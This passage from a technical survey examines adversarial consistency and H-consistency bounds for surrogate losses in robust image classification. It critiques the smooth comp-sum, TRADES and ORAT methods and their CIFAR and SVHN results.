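For the ρ-margin loss, C*(η) = min{η, 1 − η}, so the two maximisation problems are identical and R_φ̃(all) = R_γ(all). Since the surrogate is never below the adversarial zero-one loss, every measurable f satisfies the same inequality as in families closed under scaling:

R_γ(f) − R_γ(all) ≤ R_φ̃(f) − R_φ̃(all).

Equal minima alone would not be enough to ensure that minimising the surrogate risk minimises the adversarial risk. Meunier and colleagues showed that the lowest adversarial risk also equals the lowest surrogate risk for the halved sigmoid, ½(1 − tanh(kt)), which falls from 1 to 0. But this loss is only 1/2 at zero, so its surrogate risk does not bound the adversarial risk from above. In the ball example, the surrogate risk of fₙ tends to the minimum, 1/2, while the adversarial risk of fₙ is 1.

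### When convex losses still succeed

Both classes having the same distribution is an extreme case. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, worked out which distributions cause convex losses to fail. An adversarial Bayes classifier is a set A of inputs such that predicting +1 on A and −1 elsewhere gives the lowest possible adversarial risk. At least one such set always exists, and there may be several.

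Some differences between these sets are harmless. Frank calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ equivalent if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. If all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent, the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) introduced this concept and showed that the union and the intersection are always adversarial Bayes classifiers, so only the sets in between need checking.

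In the ball example, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting +1 nowhere are both optimal. The set of all points except the centre lies between them but has adversarial risk 1, so uniqueness fails. This is also the set on which fₙ is positive.

Frank's theorem assumes that the inputs have a probability density, which excludes data concentrated on isolated points. Under this assumption, a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss is adversarially consistent for the distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Equivalently, some optimal attack leaves no probability on inputs with η* = 1/2. If such inputs have positive probability, a learner can give them scores just above and just below zero while barely increasing the surrogate loss.

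For two equally likely Gaussian classes on the line, with means −1 and 1 and the same variance, convex losses are consistent exactly when γ < 1. In that case, the best attack moves each class towards the other by γ, and the moved labels are evenly split only at the midpoint, which has probability zero. For γ ≥ 1, the adversary can place one class exactly on top of the other, so η* is 1/2 everywhere and uniqueness fails. No classifier then beats a constant, but minimising a convex surrogate can still lead to a classifier that does worse than a constant.

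If the two Gaussians have the same mean but different variances, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique for every γ. But Frank cites a distribution on which it is not unique for any positive γ, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. A small perturbation radius therefore does not guarantee uniqueness. Frank left open which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier, and the method for checking uniqueness applies only in one dimension.

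### How fast the adversarial risk falls

Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* supplies bounds over all measurable functions, without minimizability gaps. Suppose that some attack maximising E*[C*(η*)] keeps η* at least β away from 1/2 at almost every moved input. This is the Massart condition, applied to the attacked data. If C*(1/2 − β) < φ(0), then

R_γ(f) − R_γ(all) ≤ 2.62/(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − β)) · [R_φ̃(f) − R_φ̃(all)],

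where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. For losses with C*(1/2) < φ(0), one can set β = 0, and the bound holds for every distribution.

The constant comes from balancing two cases, both for a moved input that has a correct score even though the adversary could have reached an error from the original input. If the score is above some cut-off b, changing its sign raises the surrogate loss by at least φ(0) − φ(b). If the score is below b, it is close enough to zero that the conditional regret is at least φ(b) − C*(1/2 − β). These two amounts add up to the denominator, G. Frank chooses b so that they are about 0.38G and 0.62G, which gives both cases the same factor once the ordinary errors on the moved data are included.

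| Loss | β | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 0 | 5.2 |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1 − tanh(t − 0.2) | 0 | 13.3 |
| Hinge | 0.25 | 5.2 |
| Hinge | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Logistic | 0.25 | 13.9 |
| Logistic | 0.1 | 90 |

The constant can be improved, since the direct argument for the ρ-margin loss gives a factor of 1. Over bounded linear functions, the factor for the hinge loss at β = 0.1 was only 3, but that bound also included the surrogate's minimizability gap, which can be large.

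Labels that are certain before an attack can become uncertain after it. The points at −0.1 and 0.1 have certain labels, so β = 1/2 before the attack, but β falls to 0 after an attack with γ = 0.2. The noise condition still holds after the attack in one of Frank's examples, where the inputs are uniform over two intervals separated by a distance of 2δ, and label +1 has probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. For γ ≤ δ, the adversary gains nothing by moving the data, so β stays at 1/4.

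If η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but uniqueness still holds, a weaker bound applies to convex losses. Let N(t) be the probability that η* is within t of 1/2, or the smallest concave function above that probability if it is not concave itself. Let Ψ be the error transformation for ordinary classification over all functions, which is t for the hinge loss and, for small t, of order t² for the logistic and exponential losses. For a small surrogate excess z, the adversarial excess is at most

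6·[q + √(2e·N(q)·ln(1/(2N(q))))], where q = Ψ⁻¹(z/6).

The exponent depends on N as well as on the loss. In Frank's Gaussian example, where the means are at most √2 standard deviations apart and γ is less than half the distance between them, N(t) is at most a constant times t. Substituting this bound into the formula gives the last two rows below.

| Condition | Losses | Order of the bound for small z |
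|---|---|---|
| C*(1/2) < φ(0) | ρ-margin, shifted sigmoid | z |
| η* at least β > 0 away from 1/2 | Hinge, logistic, exponential | z |
| N(t) proportional to t | Hinge | z^(1/2), times √ln(1/z) |
| N(t) proportional to t | Logistic, exponential | z^(1/4), times √ln(1/z) |

The bounds establish a rate of convergence, but their large constants make them too loose to certify a trained classifier. If N(t) = 2t, a hinge excess of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.25, and an excess of 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative. For the logistic loss, even an excess of 10⁻⁸ gives a bound of 0.40. Frank says the factor of 6 appears to be an artefact of the proof and leaves open how tight the bounds are.

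### Moving the threshold

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, reach a more favourable conclusion about convex losses. They prove that adversarial training with the logistic loss can bring a shallow network arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial logistic risk of any measurable function. They also prove that such a network has nearly optimal adversarial zero-one risk with the right threshold for turning its scores into labels.

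The negative results fix that threshold at zero. In the ball example, the scores of fₙ lie between −1/n and 1/n. If the classifier predicts +1 only for scores above 2/n, it predicts −1 everywhere, and its adversarial risk falls from 1 to 1/2, the best possible.

Li and Telgarsky explain this by writing the adversarial convex risk of f as an integral over all thresholds t. The integrand is the adversarial zero-one risk of f − t, with a weight of −φ′(t) on errors under label +1 and −φ′(−t) on errors under label −1. If the convex risk is nearly minimal, this weighted risk must be nearly minimal for most thresholds, but it can be far from minimal on a short interval. For fₙ, that interval has length 2/n and contains zero for every n, and its contribution to the integral vanishes as n grows.

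For the logistic loss with a natural logarithm, their theorem gives

inf over t of R_γ(f − t) − R_γ(all) ≤ 1.22·√(R_φ̃(f) − R_φ̃(all)).

If the excess logistic risk is 0.0001, the excess adversarial risk at the best threshold is therefore at most about 0.012. This bound holds for every distribution on the unit ball, without any uniqueness assumption. No such bound is possible when the threshold is fixed at zero.

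The threshold should not be hard to find if one can compute exact attacks. For each held-out example, one needs only the lowest and highest scores in the perturbation ball. An example labelled +1 is robustly correct when its lowest score is above the threshold, and one labelled −1 when its highest score is below it. These scores are enough to compute the adversarial error on the held-out examples at every threshold.

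A better threshold fixes only the failures that the adversary causes. With inputs at −0.5 and 0.5, 10% of labels flipped and γ = 0.45, the zero function minimises the logistic surrogate over linear functions. With a different threshold, it becomes a constant classifier, whose adversarial risk is 1/2, while the best linear function has an adversarial risk of 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem, because the surrogate excess is defined relative to the minimum over all functions, and the zero function's surrogate risk is far above that minimum.

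The training result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random initial weights, where gradient descent updates only the hidden weights. It assumes exact attacks. Training stops if the weights move too far from their starting point, and the learner keeps the iterate with the lowest training risk. As the number of examples n grows, the adversarial logistic risk converges with probability one to the lowest value over all measurable functions, provided the network has width √n, training runs for n steps and the scaling is suitable.

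The positive and negative theorems are compatible because the training theorem is about the logistic risk, and a low logistic risk does not imply a low adversarial risk at threshold zero.

### From all functions to large networks

As a family of networks grows, it can approximate more functions. Li and Telgarsky show that continuous functions can come as close to the lowest adversarial convex risk as measurable ones, so the ideal classifier's discontinuity doesn't prevent networks from approaching that risk in the limit. Failures caused by restricting the family should therefore fade as it grows, leaving those caused by the adversary.

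Limiting the weights does not prevent the failure that the adversary causes. Suppose both classes are uniform on the interval from −γ to γ, and take the function min{|x| − 1/n, 1/n}. Its slope never exceeds 1, and a small ReLU network can represent it exactly. Its scores rise from −1/n at the centre to 1/n a short distance away, so its adversarial risk is 1 once n is at least 2/γ. Its hinge risk is at most 1 + 1/n, so minimising the surrogate does not rule it out.

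The same limits do weaken the guarantee for the ρ-margin loss, which rewards a function for changing quickly from −ρ to ρ at the decision boundary. Suppose that H contains every function whose score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The argument for linear functions of bounded norm then extends to any classifier, with h equal to L times the signed distance to its decision boundary, cut off at ρ and −ρ. A minimiser ĥ of the surrogate over H therefore satisfies

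R_γ(ĥ) ≤ R_{γ+ρ/L}(all).

Real architectures contain only some of the functions that this guarantee requires.

Early stopping also acts as a restriction, because it keeps Li and Telgarsky's network close to its initial weights. To come within ε of the lowest logistic risk, their theorem requires a width of order 1/ε⁸ and, for a fixed perturbation radius, a sample of order 1/ε¹⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors and a complexity term that may itself grow. Halving ε therefore multiplies the required width by at least 256 and the required sample by at least 1,024. These conditions are sufficient and may be very pessimistic, but they do not show that any network of practical size behaves like the family of all measurable functions.

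In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) find a similar contrast for the adversarial zero-one risk itself. Earlier work constructed problems in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Morris and colleagues show that, when any classifier is allowed and the data are sufficiently regular, the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within order √γ of the best ordinary boundary, and within order γ if that boundary is smooth. Their finite-sample version needs at least γ^(−1.5d) examples in d dimensions, ignoring constants, which is 10¹⁵ examples for γ = 0.1 and d = 10.

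Network size can matter in practice well before these limits. Li and Telgarsky recall that Mądry and colleagues observed small networks ending up predicting a single class under adversarial training. If the classes are more than 2γ apart and the labels are certain, an unrestricted learner would reach zero adversarial risk with either the logistic loss or the ρ-margin loss. On such data, the choice between these losses matters only because the network, the sample and the optimiser are limited.

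## Do the results extend to many classes, and do the losses they suggest perform better?

The adversarial bounds described so far apply to two classes, whereas the usual image benchmarks have ten or a hundred. With c classes, a classifier h gives every input one score per class, h₁(x), …, h_c(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of class y is its lead over its closest rival:

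m(x, y) = h_y(x) − max h_y′(x) over all y′ ≠ y.

The adversarial zero-one loss of an example (x, y) is 1 if m(x′, y) ≤ 0 for some x′ within γ of x, and 0 otherwise. A tie for the highest score therefore counts as an error whichever label is correct, just as a score of zero does with two classes.

### Three ways to build a multi-class loss

*Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) studied three families of losses, each built from a margin loss φ. The max loss applies φ to the margin. The sum loss applies φ to the correct class's lead over each other class and adds up the results. The constrained loss requires the scores to sum to zero and penalises high scores for the wrong classes. The table shows which choices of φ give a useful H-consistency bound when there is no adversary and c is at least 3.

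| Family | Loss for label y | φ with a bound | φ without a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | φ(m(x, y)) | ρ-margin | hinge, squared hinge, exponential |
| Sum | Σ φ(h_y(x) − h_y′(x)) over y′ ≠ y | squared hinge, exponential, ρ-margin | hinge |
| Constrained | Σ φ(−h_y′(x)) over y′ ≠ y | hinge, squared hinge, exponential, ρ-margin | – |

The max loss fails with every convex, non-increasing φ. Suppose that at some input two labels each have probability 1/2 and a third never occurs. The margins of the two likely labels add up to at most zero, so by convexity the average loss is at least φ(0), and equal scores for all three labels attain this value. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of the third label, it is always wrong, although an error rate of 1/2 is possible.

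Convex functions fail in all three loss families under attack. Awasthi and colleagues state this result for two classes, but a symmetry argument extends it to more. Suppose all the probability is at one input where labels 1 and 2 are equally likely. Swapping the scores that any h in H gives these two classes then leaves its surrogate risk unchanged. All three attacked losses are convex in the scores, so the average of h and its swapped version has a surrogate risk no higher than that of h. But this average gives classes 1 and 2 the same score everywhere, so it is wrong under either label and its adversarial risk is 1, when 1/2 is possible. The argument applies to any H that contains these averages, such as the linear functions, and it also covers cross-entropy.

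### The bounds with the ρ-margin function

With the ρ-margin function, all three families have an adversarial H-consistency bound for every distribution. The theorems assume that H is symmetric, meaning that the scoring function for each class is chosen from the same collection, independently of the other classes. Linear functions and networks with separate output weights for each class satisfy this.

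The bound for the max loss assumes only symmetry. It has the same form as the binary bound, with a factor of max{1, ρ/a}, where a is the margin that functions in H can achieve throughout the ball around the least favourable input, excluding inputs at which no function in H is robust. For linear functions with biases between −B and B, a is 2B if some inputs are within γ of the origin, because one class can score B while all the others score −B. With ρ = 1 and B = 0.25, the factor is 2.

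For the sum loss, the factor is 1:

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ R_sum(h) − R_sum(H) + M_sum(H) − M_γ(H).

But the theorem also requires that, at each input, some function in H keeps all c scores in the same order and at least ρ apart throughout the ball. Constant scores can do this if 2B ≥ (c − 1)ρ. With ρ = 1, the bias limit B must be at least 4.5 for this with ten classes and 49.5 with a hundred, though a smaller ρ allows a smaller B. The constrained loss needs a function that keeps the score of every class except the most likely one at −ρ or below. Since the scores sum to zero, the most likely class must then score at least (c − 1)ρ.

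The order of all the scores matters, for example, when an input has three classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the scores are at least ρ apart, the sum loss of a label is the number of classes ranked above it.

| Ranking of the classes in the ball | Sum loss, average | Surrogate regret | Adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 throughout | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 throughout | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
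| 2, 1, 3 throughout | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 exchange first place, 3 last | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The surrogate regret is never below the adversarial regret, and the last two rows show that the factor of 1 cannot be smaller. The second row shows a drawback of this loss, which is that it penalises a classifier for ranking the unlikely classes wrongly, even though this has no effect on its predictions. If no single function in H ranks all the classes correctly at every input, this penalty adds to the surrogate's minimizability gap even when the best classifier in H makes the right predictions.

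### From the ρ-margin function to a loss one can train with

Because the ρ-margin function gives almost no gradient on misclassified examples, two papers from 2023 replace it with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, start from the sum loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, start from a broader family that they call comp-sum losses:

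Φ^τ(Σ exp(h_y′(x) − h_y(x)) over y′ ≠ y), where Φ^τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ).

At τ = 1, Φ^τ(u) is ln(1 + u) and the loss is cross-entropy. At τ = 0, the loss is the sum loss with the exponential function. At τ = 2, it is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

The construction has three steps.

1. Replace the exponential function of each lead with the ρ-margin function, and take the largest value of the loss over the ball. Call the result L_ρ.
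2. Bound the effect of the attack. The slope of Φ^τ is at most 1 and that of the ρ-margin function is at most 1/ρ, so the attack raises the loss by at most 1/ρ times the total change in the c − 1 leads. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that total is at most √(c − 1) times the Euclidean length of the vector of changes.
3. What remains is the loss on the clean input. There, put the exponential function back in the form exp(−t/ρ), which is never below the ρ-margin function.

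Let D(x, y) be the vector of leads h_y(x) − h_y′(x). The resulting "smooth adversarial comp-sum loss" is

L_smooth = (comp-sum loss of h/ρ on the clean input) + ν · sup ‖D(x′, y) − D(x, y)‖,

where the supremum is over the ball and ν is at least √(c − 1)/ρ. Training minimises the average of this loss plus weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to approximate the supremum.

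For example, let c = 3 and τ = ρ = 1, and suppose the worst perturbation lowers the correct class's leads over the other two classes from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2.5. L_ρ is zero, since both leads are at least ρ. Cross-entropy on the attacked input is 0.37. The smooth loss is 0.17 for the clean input plus √2 × 1.12 = 1.58 for the change in the leads, or 1.75 in total. The classifier is correct by a margin of 1 even under attack, so most of its smooth loss comes from the looseness of the upper bound.

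### What the upper bound gives away

If H is symmetric and can keep its scores ρ apart, L_ρ has the adversarial bound

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ (1/Φ^τ(1)) · [R_ρ(h) − R_ρ(H) + M_ρ(H)] − M_γ(H),

where R_ρ and M_ρ are the risk and gap for L_ρ. The factor is 1.44 for τ = 1 and 1.16 for τ = 0.4. Mao and colleagues print it as Φ^τ(1) instead of 1/Φ^τ(1), which cannot be right for τ > 0. With two classes and a certain label, a classifier that is wrong throughout the ball has an adversarial regret of 1, but its surrogate regret can be as low as Φ^τ(1), which is 0.69 for τ = 1.

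Since L_smooth is never below L_ρ, the inequality still holds if R_smooth(h) replaces R_ρ(h). Mao and colleagues give this guarantee for the smooth loss, and the 2023 paper by Awasthi and colleagues gives the equivalent for the sum loss. But the bracket still subtracts R_ρ(H), the lowest risk for L_ρ, so it is not an estimation error for L_smooth. Even for an exact minimiser of the smooth loss, the bracket contains R_smooth(H) − R_ρ(H), which training cannot remove.

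The smooth loss itself has no useful H-consistency bound. For τ between 0 and 1, the loss, including its penalty term, is convex in the scores, so the symmetry argument applies when two labels are equally likely.

For linear functions the problem also affects data without label noise. With two classes, a single score w·x + b and ρ = 1, the version of the smooth loss built on the logistic function is

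log₂(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + νγ‖w‖.

This is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on the norm of w. Suppose the inputs −a and a are equally likely, with labels −1 and +1. If a > γ, the function f(x) = x has an adversarial risk of zero. But with ν = 1, the slope of the smooth risk at w = 0 is γ − a/(2 ln 2), which is non-negative when a is at most 1.39γ. For γ = 0.1 and a = 0.13, the zero function therefore minimises the smooth loss, and its adversarial risk is 1. The plain supremum-based logistic loss avoids this failure if the weights are unlimited, because it has a valid bound without gaps on robustly realizable data.

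At a = 0.3 the minimiser is robust, with w close to 4. But its smooth risk is 0.78, so the guarantee only bounds its adversarial risk by 0.78.

Awasthi and colleagues argue that the gaps vanish in practice because real image datasets are robustly realizable. Their evidence is that a network trained on the training and test images together can reach 100% adversarial accuracy. A finite set of images cannot establish that the gaps vanish, and zero gaps would not be enough, since both gaps can be zero in the two-point example when the weights are unlimited.

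### The comparison with TRADES

Both papers compare their losses with TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let p(x) be the vector of class probabilities that the network computes from its scores. In the form that Awasthi and colleagues give, the TRADES loss is

(cross-entropy on the clean input) + (1/λ) · sup over x′ of the cross-entropy between p(x) and p(x′).

Like the smooth loss, TRADES is a clean loss plus a penalty for how much an attack changes the output, but the two losses measure that change differently. With two classes, λ = 1 and an attack that lowers the correct class's lead by 1, the smooth loss always adds ν. TRADES adds about 0.04 if the lead falls from 5 to 4 and about 0.79 if it falls from 0.5 to −0.5. TRADES therefore concentrates its penalty on inputs near the decision boundary, whereas the smooth loss also penalises changes that could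 not affect the prediction.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that TRADES is not H-consistent over unit-norm linear functions, even for some robustly realizable distributions, and that a smooth loss with a suitable ρ is H-consistent on the same distributions. This advantage is weaker than it sounds because, with ‖w‖ = 1 and Euclidean perturbations, the penalty in the smooth loss is γ/ρ for every function and so does not affect which function is best. The smooth loss in the theorem also applies the non-convex ρ-margin function to the clean input, so the result is about the ordinary ρ-margin loss with ρ adapted to the data, as in the Segments experiment. In their experiments, they replaced the ρ-margin function with the logistic and exponential functions.

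On evenly split labels, TRADES can even do better than the smooth logistic loss. The binary formula is

ln(1 + exp(−y·h(x))) + sup ln(1 + exp(−h(x)h(x′)/λ)).

The second term is lower when h keeps one sign throughout the ball and its scores are far from zero. With λ = 1 and an evenly split input, the zero function has a risk of 1.39, and any function whose sign changes in the ball has at least that risk. The constant function 1 has a risk of 1.13. For λ below 4, the loss thus favours a robust function in the example on which convex losses fail. This depends on using cross-entropy in the penalty. If the penalty were the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(x) and p(x′), which is zero whenever the two are equal, constant functions would have no penalty and the zero function would again be optimal.

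### The experiments

The two 2023 papers tested their losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). The adversary could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The baseline was a carefully tuned version of TRADES that Gowal and colleagues published in 2020. All the methods used WideResNets, which are convolutional networks named by their depth and width. WRN-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. No method used extra or generated training images.

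The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, under a 40-step gradient attack on the margin, and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of three attacks that use the network's gradients and one that only queries its outputs. Each entry is a mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Data and network | Clean: TRADES | Clean: sum | Clean: comp-sum | AutoAttack: TRADES | AutoAttack: sum | AutoAttack: comp-sum |
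|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 ± 0.04 | 86.63 ± 0.24 | 86.16 ± 0.16 | 57.05 ± 0.17 | 57.46 ± 0.12 | 57.77 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 ± 0.16 | 86.71 ± 0.08 | 85.59 ± 0.17 | 56.70 ± 0.14 | 57.13 ± 0.18 | 57.41 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 ± 0.18 | 86.07 ± 0.14 | 84.50 ± 0.33 | 55.19 ± 0.23 | 55.66 ± 0.16 | 55.79 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 ± 0.31 | 62.25 ± 0.26 | 63.10 ± 0.24 | 29.93 ± 0.14 | 30.63 ± 0.10 | 31.05 ± 0.15 |
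| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 ± 0.13 | 94.31 ± 0.17 | 93.98 ± 0.12 | 57.84 ± 0.19 | 58.08 ± 0.15 | 58.13 ± 0.12 |

Both new losses beat TRADES in every row, on clean images and under AutoAttack. The gains under AutoAttack are small, at 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.1 on CIFAR-100, and 0.2 to 0.3 on SVHN, where they are not much larger than the spread between runs. The standard deviations leave out the error from using a finite test set, which for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points at an accuracy near 57%, although part of this error cancels when every network is tested on the same images.

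The gains are larger under the gradient attack, at 1.1 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points on SVHN. More than half of this advantage disappears under the stronger attack, which suggests that part of it comes from the new losses making networks harder to attack with the gradient method, rather than from greater robustness.

Clean accuracy improved more clearly, by 1.3 to 1.7 points with the sum loss and by 0.2 to 2.5 points with the comp-sum loss. On CIFAR-10, the sum loss has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than the comp-sum loss, so their results may differ partly because they balance clean and robust accuracy differently.

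These comparisons date from 2023, and the state-of-the-art claim based on them covered only methods that used no additional data. Zhong repeated the claim in 2025, using the same 2020 baseline. The figures are best read as a comparison of losses under one training recipe, and they do not show how either loss ranks against later methods.

### Does consistency explain the gain?

The losses trained in both papers do not satisfy the conditions of the H-consistency guarantees, although both papers present the results as support for choosing losses by those guarantees. Mao and colleagues set ρ = ν = 1, but their derivation requires ν to be at least √(c − 1)/ρ, which is 3 for ten classes and 9.9 for a hundred. Awasthi and colleagues require only ν ≥ 1/ρ for the ρ-margin function, which is too small when there are many classes. If ρ = ν = 1 and an attack lowers all nine leads of a ten-class classifier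 from 1 to 0, the attacked ρ-margin sum loss is 9, while the smooth loss with the logistic function is only about 7.1, so the smooth loss is not the upper bound required for the proof.

Awasthi and colleagues also squared the norm in the penalty during training. They justify this by turning the penalty into a constraint, which can be squared without changing its meaning. That works for a single penalty term, but the training loss averages the penalty over many examples, and squaring each term changes their relative weights. The squared version can also fall below the adversarial zero-one loss. With two classes and ρ = ν = 1, an example whose margin falls from 0.2 to 0 under attack has a squared-penalty loss of 0.86 + 0.04 = 0.90, while its adversarial zero-one loss is 1.

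The results also vary little with the features that the theory identifies as important. Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 and report similar results for other common values, including τ = 1, which is cross-entropy. Without an adversary, τ matters a great deal, but the shape of the bound is a poor guide to which value is best. They trained a ResNet-34, a smaller convolutional network, with five values of τ:

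| Clean accuracy, % | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.37 | 90.28 | 92.59 | 92.03 | 90.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.87 | 65.52 | 70.93 | 69.87 | 8.99 |

If the gaps are zero and the surrogate estimation error is ε, the zero-one estimation error is at most √(2ε) for cross-entropy and cε for the mean absolute error. The second bound is lower for small enough ε, yet the mean absolute error almost completely failed on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 9%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the factor c in its bound and to the difficulty of optimising the loss. Such low accuracy suggests that optimisation was the main problem, since the bound is of little use for a network that never came close to minimising the loss.

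Differences in training could account for some of the gain over TRADES. Awasthi and colleagues trained for 800 epochs, or passes through the data, and Mao and colleagues for 400. Mao and colleagues say they followed Gowal and colleagues' settings exactly, which suggests that the TRADES networks also trained for 400 epochs. If so, the sum loss had twice as much training as TRADES. For CIFAR-100, Awasthi and colleagues also changed ρ, ν, the learning rate and the margin function. Such choices can matter more than the loss. In the papers' tables, earlier methods with the same WRN-34-20 architecture reach between 53.42% and 56.70% under AutoAttack, a range several times the gain from either new loss.

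Tuning is less likely to explain the comp-sum loss's gain, because Mao and colleagues used the same default values of ρ and ν on all three datasets. The gain most likely comes from the form of the penalty, which limits changes in the raw scores at every input instead of changes in the probabilities near the boundary. One could separate the effect of the penalty from that of consistency by combining the same penalty with clean losses that have better and worse bounds, and comparing each with TRADES at equal training time. Varying τ is a partial test of this kind, and the insensitivity to τ does not favour consistency as the explanation.

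### Ignoring the worst examples

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, obtained a bounded loss in a different way. Their method, ORAT, is meant for training data with some wrong labels. It attacks every training example, sorts the resulting losses, and discards the m largest, which probably come from mislabelled examples. It also discards the smallest losses, so that easy examples do not dominate, and minimises the average of the rest.

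With unlimited data, the sorting is equivalent to fixing two thresholds, λ and λ̂, and replacing the original margin loss ℓ with

φ(t) = min{λ̂, max(0, ℓ(t) − λ)}.

For the hinge loss with λ = 0 and λ̂ = 1, this is exactly the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. Hu and colleagues say the ρ-margin loss inspired ORAT, which they describe as the first H-consistent adversarial surrogate evaluated on real-world datasets.

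The theorem behind this claim is for binary classification and takes H to be the family of all measurable functions, although according to the text after it, H can be linear models or deep networks. The theorem also requires robustly realizable data and a function in H that attains the lowest surrogate risk. Consistency under these conditions is not unique to ORAT. The ordinary supremum-based hinge and logistic losses are also consistent on robustly realizable data, because the family of all measurable functions is closed under scaling.

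The zero-risk condition also excludes the data the method is intended for, because if a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1. Frank and Niles-Weed's condition for unrestricted functions, C*(1/2) < φ(0), gives a better justification because it covers noisy labels. For the hinge loss with λ = 0, ORAT's loss meets this condition exactly when λ̂ is below 2. If λ̂ is higher, the loss is still bounded, but scores near zero are again optimal for evenly split labels. The analysis treats the thresholds as fixed, although they come from the data.

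Hu and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 40% of the training labels altered. They compared methods under AutoAttack, including ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy.

| Data and perturbation limit | Adversarial training, % | ORAT, % |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.23 | 95.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.56 | 45.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.06 | 23.35 |
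| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 17.11 | 19.74 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 9.89 | 12.22 |

The table gives no standard deviations, and a grid search chose how many losses to discard, so the smallest differences are weak evidence. The gains on CIFAR-100 are larger, and a further comparison suggests that they come from discarding examples during training. With a tenth of the labels altered, removing the high-loss examples before adversarial training gave 19.59% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 22.27% when examples were discarded during training. With 30% altered, the figures were 17.31% and 21.35% (CIFAR-100, limit 2/255). Training that ignores most wrong labels has an obvious advantage over training that fits them, whether or not the loss is consistent.

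## What else must hold before a trained model reaches the best risk in its class?

An H-consistency bound turns a small surrogate estimation error into a small adversarial one, but training does not guarantee a small surrogate estimation error. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, the learner sees only a sample, and the optimiser may stop early. If training returns ĥ, then

R_φ̃(ĥ) − R_φ̃(H) ≤ ε_attack + ε_sample + ε_opt.

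Here ε_attack is the average amount by which the training attack falls short of the supremum at ĥ, ε_sample is the error from using a sample, and ε_opt is how far the attacked training loss of ĥ lies above its minimum over H. The attack's shortfall matters only at ĥ, because a weak attack at any other function only lowers the training loss that ĥ is compared with.

### Attacks that miss the worst perturbation

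For linear functions, ε_attack is zero because the worst perturbation has a closed-form formula, but for networks the learner has to search for it. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around an example and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that their search could not rule out isolated maxima.

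A learner can also lower the attacked training loss by making the attack fail. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. At the end of training, the network classified 94% of images correctly under this attack, 1.5% under ten-step PGD, and none under APGD, a gradient attack that adapts its step size. Accuracy under an exact attack could never exceed the network's 75% accuracy on clean images, because the adversary may leave an image unchanged.

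Even when a theorem guarantees that the training loss converges, ε_attack can still be large. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that gradient descent on a wide enough network brings the loss under the training attack down to about the lowest worst-case loss near the initial weights. This limits ε_opt, but it controls only the loss that the training attack finds.

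The learner could instead minimise a computable upper bound on the supremum. The computed training loss of ĥ is then never below its true adversarial training loss, but the looseness of the bound at the best function in H replaces ε_attack. The smooth adversarial losses have the same weakness.

### Maximising the loss without causing an error

With two classes and a margin loss, the perturbation that maximises the surrogate also causes an error if any perturbation does. With three or more classes, a perturbation that exactly maximises cross-entropy may cause no error even when another perturbation would. Robey and colleagues give an example with a linear classifier that scores the three classes as −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) has label class 1, and the adversary can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

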